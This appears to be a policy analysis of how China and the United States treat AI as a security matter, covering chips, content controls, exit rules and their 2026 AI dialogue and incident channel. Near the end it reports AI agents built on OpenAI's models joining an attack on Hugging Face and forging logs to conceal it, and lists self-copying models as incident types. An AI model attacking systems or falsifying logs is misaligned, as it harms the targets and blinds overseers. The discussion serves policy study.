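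But if putting an issue on the agenda is enough to securitize it, as this second reply holds, China securitized AI simply by adding it to the list of domains, and almost any official speech about AI would count as further proof. Vuori values the theory partly because a researcher can look for securitization and find none, as happened with nuclear weapons. The broader version helps explain why officials use security language, but researchers need the narrower one to find out whether officials have done anything unusual.

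Nyman would start with the history of the Chinese concept of security rather than assume that security means the same thing everywhere. Nyman treats security as a way of legitimating state power, which affects where money goes and what officials work on. This view explains why AI's place on the list of security areas matters even when no emergency follows, but it doesn't give a threshold for deciding when an issue has been securitized.

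A measure can reasonably be treated as exceptional if it goes well beyond how Chinese officials ordinarily handle similar matters that they have not presented as threats to survival. If the comparison were with a liberal democracy, almost every measure would look exceptional.

### Three cases

| | AI-generated content | Foreign chips | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referent object | The Party's rule | The nation's development | Humanity |
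| Main speakers | Xi and the internet regulator | Xi and the central planners | Xi, and specialists at TC260 |
| Claimed threat | Chatbots spread ideas that weaken the Party | Foreign governments cut off supplies and China falls behind | People can no longer stop an AI system |
| A claim about survival? | Yes | Partly | Occasionally |
| Audience | Companies and officials, who mostly comply | Local governments and companies, who comply unevenly | Developers and other governments, who have accepted few obligations |
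| Measures beyond ordinary Chinese practice | Few, because strict censorship already existed | Some, mainly tighter central control | None so far |

The claim that survival is at stake is clearest for AI-generated content. Xi has tied control of the internet to the Party's hold on power, and Zeng (2025) finds that ChatGPT raised the same fear about ideological and regime security. In *A Reshaped World?*, an article published in translation by CSIS, scholars at Huaqiao University also linked leadership in AI to control over information as well as to global power. Academics could help put the subject on the agenda, but only the authorities could make rules to address it.

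CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI* describes the rules that followed as imposing "cumbersome regulatory obligations" and detailed technical standards, partly to stop chatbots from producing politically undesirable answers. Such obligations would be an extraordinary burden on a software company in many countries, but Chinese publishers and websites have been subject to political censorship for decades.

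Vuori's account of institutionalized securitization fits this case well. Once a threat is well established, a single word can trigger security treatment without anyone arguing for it again. "Counter-revolution" was such a word in China. In 1997 legislators replaced counter-revolutionary crimes with crimes of "jeopardizing national security" and kept death as the maximum penalty. The Party had securitized political speech long before chatbots existed, and it extended the same treatment to what they generate.

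Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, offer a way to measure how routine this has become. They collected official AI documents from China, the United States and the European Union for 2023 to 2025, and recorded which terms appeared within fifteen words of each other. They then scored each pair with normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x, y)

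Here p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of finding each term in a stretch of text, and p(x, y) is the probability of finding both. A score of 0 means the terms occur together about as often as they would by chance, and a score of 1 means they always occur together.

In the Chinese documents, the terms most strongly associated with *anquan* were "stability" (0.242), "testing" (0.226), "rights and interests" (0.225), "threateningness" (0.214) and "filing" (0.196). These associations are fairly weak compared with the one between "safety" and "health" in the European documents, which scored 0.517. The most influential Chinese terms, judged by their links to other well-connected terms, were "generated content" and "labelling".

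"Stability" suggests a political concern, but "testing" and "filing" are terms from everyday administration. Guo and Zhang had also expected "society" to be close to *anquan*, but it was not in the top five, while "rights and interests" was. The results warrant some caution, because a collection that includes labelling rules will make labelling look important, and word patterns can't show how strictly officials enforce a rule. Still, they are consistent with a security concern that is now handled through routine administration.

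Whether reliance on foreign chips threatens China's survival depends on how closely one ties survival to development. Vuori notes that Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, distinguished "existential" security issues from "developmental" ones. Xi's government has blurred that distinction. Its 2025 white paper describes a failure to develop as the greatest insecurity, so losing access to advanced chips can count as a threat to the nation even when no invasion is imminent.

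Bartley argues that American export bans led Beijing to deepen its securitization of chips, memory and computing power. The Party takes direct control of technologies it considers vital and makes companies and research institutes comply, while local governments and markets still have considerable freedom in ordinary industries. This difference is the kind of evidence the threshold requires.

The evidence is uneven, however. Bartley dates the shift towards central coordination to 2022, but one of the two planning documents cited as evidence came out in July 2021. Both use mild language about coordinating and guiding local efforts. In July 2025 Xi was still criticizing local governments for "reckless investment" in strategic industries, which suggests that they were not following central direction. China was also far from its goal of making 70 percent of its own semiconductors by 2025. Bartley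 reports estimates of about 30 percent in 2024, with investment a trillion dollars short of what was needed.

China's suspended export rules on rare earths were more drastic, but they served more to pressure others than to relieve its own chip shortage. Chips are therefore only partly securitized. There is a serious claim of danger and there are some unusual measures, but the audience often puts its own interests first.

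In July 2026 Xi, the most authoritative speaker in China, called for measures to "forestall loss of control" of AI. TC260 has gone further and listed threats to human survival among the dangers that need prompt action. China would be close to macrosecuritization if statements like these were enough, but securitization requires more than statements.

The measures are much weaker. China has included AI in its national emergency plan, but governments routinely plan for floods and epidemics too. It also has a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) credits leading experts with creating it. A new institute is a sensible but ordinary response to a serious problem. Exceptional measures might include stopping a company from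 training a model, taking control of a dangerous system or letting foreign inspectors into a Chinese laboratory. China has announced no such measures, and it doesn't even have a binding requirement for developers to test for loss of control.

In the same speech, Xi asked countries to stop overstretching national security in AI. Securitization theorists would call this desecuritization, an attempt to stop treating an issue as a threat and return it to normal politics. Vuori finds that China's main effort in global security debates has been to desecuritize its relations with other great powers. That helps explain why China might warn about uncontrollable AI without demanding emergency powers. A global emergency could justify outside interference in Chinese laboratories and give Washington another argument for restricting Chinese technology. Chinese leaders therefore seem to treat loss of control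 much as they treat climate change in Vuori's study, as a global problem that they have politicized but not securitized.

### What China has securitized

China has securitized parts of AI policy, but not AI as a whole. Political content is the clearest example, although the Party's fear of hostile speech is much older than AI. The supply of chips and computing power is the most significant new example, but it is only partly securitized. Claims that "China has securitized AI" are usually true of one or both of these areas, but become misleading when writers extend them to the risk of losing control of AI systems.

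The security services' own use of AI is another source of confusion. In *AI Empowerment of National Security* (2025), Zhu distinguishes writers who see AI as a tool for security work from those who see it as a new threat, and argues that China needs a view that combines the two. Most of Zhu's examples are of AI as a tool, used to analyse intelligence, watch borders and protect infrastructure. The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that Chinese authorities use AI in policing, courts and prisons, and argues that China's definition of AI safety puts the regime's security above human wellbeing. Such surveillance can be part of a harsh security campaign, but the supposed threat is a person or a group, not AI, which the government wants to use more in these settings.

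Much of the rest is regulation that would make sense without any security doctrine. Officials who set rules for self-driving cars, customer-service agents or the labelling of synthetic images may cite the holistic concept in the opening paragraph, as Chinese officials do in many fields. But engineers can fix a problem such as a car braking too late by improving its sensor, and they don't need emergency powers to do it.

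## Whether China and the United States are securitizing AI in response to each other

Chinese officials describe American chip controls as an attempt to hold their country back. American officials defend the controls by pointing to China's armed forces and its ambitions in AI. It is easy to conclude that each government treats AI as a security matter because the other does, but that is only one of three possible claims, and each needs different evidence:

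- Independent securitization: each government treats AI as a matter of survival for its own reasons. The evidence would be a domestic cause that came before the rival's move, or a measure that stayed in place after the rival relented.
- Mutual securitization: each government does so partly because the other does. The rival must have acted first, officials should give that act as a reason, and the measure should fit the supposed provocation. This has to hold in both directions.
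- A common threat: both governments present AI itself as a danger to something they share, such as humanity. The evidence would be leaders who name AI systems as the danger, and measures that bind a government's own developers.

All three can be true of different parts of AI policy. For instance, China's censorship of chatbots extends a system much older than its dispute with the United States over chips.

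A government can also react to a rival's strength without reacting to the rival's security policy. If Washington restricts chip exports because China's army is growing stronger, that is ordinary rivalry. It becomes mutual securitization only if Washington is also responding to China's treatment of AI as a security matter.

### The American record from 2021 to 2025

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, a year after China published its plan to lead the world in AI. In their March 2021 final report, the commissioners wrote that they took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. They recommended using "choke points", meaning equipment that only a few companies in allied countries can make, to slow China's progress in chipmaking. Bartley traces a package of bills in Congress that year, which included subsidies for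 American chip factories, to the commission's advice.

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Announcing the rules, Assistant Secretary Thea Rozman Kendler said that China sought to lead the world in AI by 2030 and was using advanced computing to watch its citizens and modernize its military. The measure was arguably exceptional, because Washington had long used export controls against particular companies and military goods but was now denying a whole class of commercial chips to an entire country.

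President Joe Biden's national security memorandum on AI, signed in October 2024, warned that the United States could lose ground to strategic competitors if its military and intelligence agencies adopted AI too slowly. It also asked the US AI Safety Institute to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. A month later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a program like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. The commission only advises Congress, so its recommendation is better evidence of how Washington talked about AI than of what the government did.

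In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip licensing worldwide. The rule also added a control on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of certain advanced closed models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". His complaint resembles Beijing's charge that Washington overstretches the concept of national security, but Lutnick was criticizing American regulation of American companies. The center kept its work on cyber and biological risks and took on the evaluation of foreign models.

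The White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan called for stricter enforcement of chip controls, resistance to Chinese influence in international bodies, and Commerce Department checks of Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. Rivalry with China had become the main theme, but the plan still called for the department to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

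### Washington in autumn 2026

President Donald Trump's remarks on AI risk changed several times between September and November 2026. On 14 September, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). Ten days later, before receiving Xi at the White House, he wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). In early November, he was quoted as saying he did not mind guardrails, provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed robust regulation (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

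The administration's actions were more consistent than its statements. On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026).

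Putting an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy is a clear sign that Washington sees AI as a security matter. The accord is about the safety of American companies' own systems, so the administration may have threats besides China in mind. But voluntary audits are far from an emergency measure.

The toughest American measure of the season came on 16 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a rule intended to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in other countries. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can still train a model over the internet on the same chip in Malaysia.

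According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs an American licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 of them. Companies train frontier models on much larger clusters, with tens of thousands of chips.

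The rule also applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers after an innocent purchase. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, except those to some American-owned buyers. A separate part tightens checks on factories that make advanced chips for designers Washington has not approved.

### Chinese measures aimed at the United States

China has fewer ways to deny the United States something it needs for AI. Apart from the suspended rules on rare earths, Beijing has mostly restricted its own companies and citizens.

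In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licences for some chips. Beijing then held back its own companies until July, when Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (*South China Morning Post*, 2026) thought that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and still aimed for self-sufficiency.

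The first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), published by Tom's Hardware, reports that each company's American licence probably covered up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the Chinese mainland. By then, domestic chips already dominated China's market. In November, *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (CNews, 2026) reported that hundreds of thousands of H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them onto the mainland.

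The two governments' rules now affect the same chips. Beijing wants most of the imported chips kept abroad, but Washington's November rule restricts data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies. A company like ByteDance could therefore find it hard to use chips that both governments have partly approved, unless its existing licences cover those data centers.

Beijing has also tried to keep its AI specialists at home. According to *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, it already limited foreign travel by nuclear scientists, important university researchers and executives of state companies. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek also needed approval to travel abroad. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), which the site ChinaTechNews republished, connects these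 limits with fears that Western companies were poaching talent.

A legal basis followed in the State Council's exit and entry rules, in force since 15 September. Article 4 allows the commerce authorities to bar a citizen from leaving if that person has broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Other exit bans in the same article last from six months to three years, but this one has no stated limit. Article 6 requires officials to give the person written reasons, unless doing so might harm national security or a criminal investigation.

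In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said that officials could easily adjust such vague terms and that outsiders would learn how far the power reached only from actual cases. In late September, Bloomberg's sources said China had gone further and now required the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives to get permission even for short trips, though it had not imposed a general ban.

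### What came first

| Date | American measure | Chinese measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2017 | | Guidelines for a national chip industry, then the AI plan |
| March 2021 | A national commission recommends choke points | |
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips | |
| 30 September 2025 | Restrictions spread to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | |
| 9 October 2025 | | Export rules on rare earths |
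| November 2025 | Suspension for a year | Suspension for a year |
| January 2026 | Looser review of some chip sales | |
| July to September 2026 | | Limited H200 purchases; new exit rules |
| 16 November 2026 | Limits on remote access to chips | A threat of countermeasures the next day |

China was trying to develop its own chips years before the 2022 U.S. export controls, so they cannot have started that effort. The controls may still have changed its pace and methods, as Bartley argues, but the evidence that China moved toward central control after 2022 is mixed.

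Events in the autumn of 2025 look much more like a direct exchange. China announced its rules on rare earths nine days after the American rule on subsidiaries. Chinese officials must have drafted such detailed regulations earlier, but they could have chosen when to announce them. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the American rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, and China suspended its own rules for the same period. The matching suspensions are good evidence that the two governments had come to treat the measures as a pair.

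When Washington relaxed its limits on H200 chips, Beijing did not follow, as it would have if each side simply copied the other. It blocked most purchases of the chip, though Chinese companies badly wanted it, and eased the limits when they ran short of computing power for training. This fits a long-term industrial policy better than back-and-forth retaliation. It also fits a delayed reaction to the loss of supply in 2022, which gave Beijing good reason not to depend on the same supplier again. The order of events alone is not enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

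### Which governments name the other's acts

American officials have often named China as a reason to treat AI as a security matter. The commissioners of 2021 cited its ambition, and Kendler cited the goal for 2030 in its 2017 plan. Chinese planners had written in that plan that the main developed countries already saw AI as a way to protect their national security, so each government can point to an earlier act by the other. Tracing who moved first soon leads back to a time before either country had taken any exceptional measure.

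The reasons for the November rule are narrower. The bureau's announcement does not name China, and it gives the purpose as closing a gap in existing restrictions. The rule responds to how Chinese companies were using rented computers. It does not cite the holistic concept, Chinese purchasing limits or the exit rules. The part of the Action Plan on censorship in Chinese models comes closer to mutual securitization, because American officials treat a product of China's political security policy as a danger to the United States.

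Beijing's spokespeople readily blame Washington. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that on 17 November the Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun said the United States had "repeatedly overstretched the concept of national security". Guo promised necessary measures in response. The Commerce Ministry made the same complaint in a statement that evening. It threatened countermeasures if the United States "insists on going its own way", according to the English version in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry announced no measures, so the statement is evidence only of a threat to respond.

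Binding Chinese rules are usually less explicit about their target. The State Council says its exit rules are meant to protect sovereignty, security and development interests, and Article 4 names no country. Other official acts are more explicit. When the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible back doors in its H20 chip, it gave a proposed American security measure as its reason, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips.

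Claims by either government that it is responding to the other should be partly discounted, because officials have other reasons to make them. Chinese diplomats have for years accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security, and blaming Washington is convenient for a ministry that would want a domestic chip industry anyway. An American official who wants money from Congress has a similar incentive to mention China.

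### The case for a spiral

In a spiral, a measure that one government considers defensive would, at each step, give the other a new reason to feel threatened. The sequence would run roughly from American officials reading China's AI plan as a bid for military advantage to their cutting off its chips. Chinese leaders would take this as proof that dependence is dangerous, push their companies toward Chinese suppliers, and stop engineers from leaving. Meanwhile, those companies would rent American chips abroad to keep up. American officials would see both the drive for independence and the rented chips as confirmation of their fears, and would close the loophole that allows the rentals.

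Most of these steps have happened. The dispute has also spread from chips to cloud computing, company takeovers and family holidays, which supports the idea. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's summary of Bloomberg's report on travel, Chinese officials grew more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion. Beijing made Meta undo the deal and moved to limit American investment in companies with sensitive technology. AFP reports that in 2026 each country accused the other of stealing the capabilities of its AI models.

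Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, that governments may increasingly see system failures as hostile intent, which could make the spiral dangerous. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid during a test that had gone wrong, two governments that already saw AI mainly as the other's weapon would find it harder to believe it was an accident. Xiao blames "excessive securitisation" mostly on Washington and says little about China's own twenty domains of security, but either government could misread the other's accident in this way.

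### The case that domestic motives are enough

Alternatively, each government might have done much the same without provocation from the other. The Party has wanted technological independence since long before 2022, and it would fear chatbots that criticize it even if American companies had never built any. China has also long restricted the travel of valuable scientists, and it now restricts AI specialists too.

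Domestic politics explains much of the timing on the US side. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes strong pressure from Congress for tougher controls. The House had already passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler to cover remote access. Days before the November rule, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule "long-awaited" and saw the affair as an influence on it. The scandal therefore probably affected the rule's timing more than its content.

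American officials have also loosened controls for domestic reasons. According to Morrison Foerster, the administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and allied governments. No Chinese concession prompted the change. Xiao also concedes part of this argument, observing that treating China only as a rival may produce domestic political consensus in Washington.

Domestic politics often determines when a government acts and how far it goes, but politicians are still arguing about issues that come from the rivalry. Lawler's bill was about Chinese access to American technology, and the Huang affair became a political crisis because of its connection with China.

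The evidence for mutual securitization is good in one area, the supply of chips and computing power. It is stronger for China's reactions to American controls than for American reactions to China's security policy. Washington has mostly responded to China's ambitions, military power and workarounds for American rules. These are real causes of fear, but they would exist even if Beijing had never listed AI as a security domain. China's controls on political content did not originate in the rivalry. Its limits on researchers' travel are a mixed case, since Beijing seems to have feared American employers and investors at least as much as the American government.

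Several years of US-approved chip sales would help settle the rest. If Beijing still kept the chips out, self-sufficiency would look like China's own goal. If it gradually let them in, that would suggest fear of another cutoff had been the main obstacle.

### The two framings compared

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what is the threat | Foreign blockades, leaks of talent and technology, hostile political content; sometimes AI itself | Chinese access to advanced chips and models; sometimes misuse of frontier models |
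| What the government protects | Party rule and national development | Military advantage and technological leadership |
| Who decides | The Party leadership, through ministries and regulators | The president and agencies, under pressure from Congress, companies and allies |
| How fast the line changes | Slowly in doctrine, faster in unpublished permissions | Quickly, and mostly in published rules |

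The threats that China and the United States associate with AI overlap less than the shared word "security" suggests. The United States worries that China will get American technology, while China worries that it won't be able to. By their own standards, success for one country would be close to failure for the other, but an AI system that escaped human control would be a failure for both.

The governments also differ in what they protect. The Party names its own survival as the foundation of security, and no American document gives a political party that status. But both governments treat technological leadership as nearly a condition of survival. China does so in its doctrine on development, and American officials do so because they believe that whoever leads in AI will also lead in military power.

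The November rule is unusual because the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is in charge of export controls, did not write it. The bureau announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Even so, companies can read the text and comment until 19 January 2027, and Congress can overrule the bureau, whereas a Chinese engineer whom officials stop at the airport may never learn why.

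American policy has changed quickly. The government adopted the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, abandoned it that May and formally repealed most of it, including the control on model weights, in November 2026. It made some chip sales to China easier in January 2026. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that companies headquartered in China needed licences wherever they operated. It addressed remote access six months later. China's doctrine changes more slowly, but its decisions about the H200 also changed within months. American policy appears to change faster partly because China made most of those H200 changes through instructions to companies that the public never saw.

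### Where the symmetry fails

The United States controls technology that China needs, while China has had no comparable leverage over American AI except through materials such as rare earths. Partly because of this imbalance, American rules mainly limit what foreigners may receive, at some cost to American sellers, while Chinese rules mainly limit what Chinese companies may buy and where Chinese people may go. Counting only the measures each country has taken against the other would turn up far more American ones, and could easily leave out much of what Beijing has done at home because of the same conflict.

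Political content is a second area where the United States has no real counterpart to China's controls. American officials have begun to examine Chinese models for Party propaganda, but American developers, unlike Chinese ones, do not have to satisfy a regulator about their chatbots' political answers before release.

Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua researcher, suggests in the same collection that the two countries should see themselves as "co-risk bearers" and not only as competitors. The two leaders also differ in how they talk about AI as a danger in itself. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", while Trump spoke more generally of common interests. The Business Times describes this as the first time the two had jointly addressed warnings of a threat to humanity. Xi has been more consistent,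 while Trump went in less than two months from calling the danger a hoax to accepting guardrails on condition that the United States stayed ahead of China. Yet Trump's government has a dated promise from named companies to hire outside auditors, and China has announced nothing equivalent for its own frontier developers. Neither country has adopted an emergency measure against AI itself, so neither has securitized it as a common threat in the strict sense.

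## What China and the United States have agreed on AI risk since 2023

China and the United States have made several joint commitments on AI risk since November 2023. Diplomats and presidents made the early ones at summits. In 2026 the subject moved into trade talks, which the Treasury led on the American side, and the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

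### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke for China, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke for the United States. Both countries joined 26 others and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration, which recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or problems of control. The signatories promised to identify shared risks, study them together and write their own policies according to the level of risk, but they set no limits on any model. On the second day, a smaller group that included the United States but not China agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

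Later that month, Xi and President Joe Biden met in California and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House and the State Department sent the American delegation, and the head of the Foreign Ministry's North American department led the Chinese one. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued separate statements. Sun Chenghao, writing in the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, says the meeting made AI a standing item in talks between the two governments. That overstates the result, since more than two years passed before the next official round.

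Presidents Biden and Xi made the two countries' first commitment to restrict a use of AI in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported it. Sun restates the principle as keeping nuclear weapons "always under human control", which is broader than what the leaders affirmed. Their wording doesn't cover the software that interprets radar data or ranks the options a commander sees, so a president could make a fully human decision based on a machine's mistaken warning. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to examine each step of a nuclear decision to find the risks.

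After Donald Trump returned to office, he and Xi met in Busan in 2025. According to Sun, both sides said they would continue mutually beneficial cooperation on AI, which is too general to count as a commitment about risk.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

After Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two countries' leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue, although Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews.

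Guo had announced only a dialogue, but Bessent said in CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety, which suggests agreed procedures. He said they could have the discussion because the United States was "in the lead", which implies that the United States could become less willing to talk if China caught up. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising the new channels were. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful and credited the summit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue.

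### AI at the trade talks

By early September the two governments had a proposed agenda, described in the Reuters report *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). According to one of Chen's sources, American officials wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. They had suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. They also wanted to raise two concerns about Chinese developers. One was distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's output, in this case allegedly without permission. The other was that a Chinese company might soon build a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos.

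Chinese officials had raised their own concern about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models strictly enough, according to Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. They also saw the talks as one of the main results they wanted from Xi's coming visit to Washington. In the same week, however, China signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed agreement among G20 members that discourages new AI-specific rules. That signature is hard to reconcile with Xi's repeated calls for AI laws, unless Beijing regards the principles as too weak to matter.

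Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade negotiations, in New York on 19 and 20 September. According to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report, Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent argued that the two leading AI powers needed to be more transparent with each other. Xinhua said only that the talks had covered issues "relating to AI". Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) adds that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

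Four days later, Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong called this the first AI dialogue held under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Unlike the Geneva talks, this arrangement gives AI a place in regular meetings between very senior officials. But it also ties AI to tariffs, so the AI talks could stop if the trade truce collapsed, even if neither side had any complaint about them. Finance and trade officials would also need help from specialists to judge whether a laboratory's safety test was sound.

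### The September texts

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. At the White House, he told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. The White House then published a fact sheet, and the Chinese government published its own list of eight results the next day, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The AI passages are almost identical, with a few differences:

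| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| The next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

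According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Foreign Ministry did not use the term in its English text, so either the agreement was looser than the White House suggested or Beijing chose not to follow it in public. The difference probably doesn't affect what the dialogue covers, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. But researchers normally reserve the term for systems far more capable than people, so readers who know only that meaning might wrongly think that Washington had agreed to discuss a future danger and Beijing present ones.

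The dates matter slightly more because an American official could say an October meeting met the deadline, while the Chinese wording requires one in November. Both governments used the phrase "next exchange", which implies that they regarded the New York talks as the first.

Both texts omit much of the American agenda. Neither government mentioned distillation, cyberattacks, information-sharing between laboratories or any duty for developers, and neither promised to test models. Both said their armed forces would work on crisis communication, and the Chinese text includes a promise of a memorandum on this as soon as possible. Neither government connected this work with AI.

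The Trump administration quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote in a post quoted by Stan that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said during the visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthrough in the visit as a whole, though analysts valued the new working-level contacts.

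### What counts as an incident

No public document defines what counts as an AI incident for the channel. In September, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain. Both points were still unclear as of 17 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

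In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security. In November he spoke of "serious incidents", and EconoTimes reports that he wanted each side to be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving its own models. An incident could be serious without being judged a threat to national security. Laurie Chen reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and forged logs to hide what they had done. That was plainly a serious incident involving an American company's models, but Washington could have decided that a break-in at a private company did not affect national security, and sent no warning.

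Adopting the phrase "national security" would not solve the problem, because in China it also covers political security. A Chinese official could sincerely consider it a national security incident if a foreign chatbot spread criticism of the Party, while an American official would see a product working normally. The channel needs a list of events, such as an agent entering a computer system without permission or a model copying itself to an outside server.

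A government can warn another only about incidents it knows about. OpenAI and outside researchers gave their account of the Hugging Face attack in late August, more than a month after it happened. The September texts do not require companies to report such incidents promptly to their own governments, so warnings between the two governments could arrive late even if the channel were staffed day and night.

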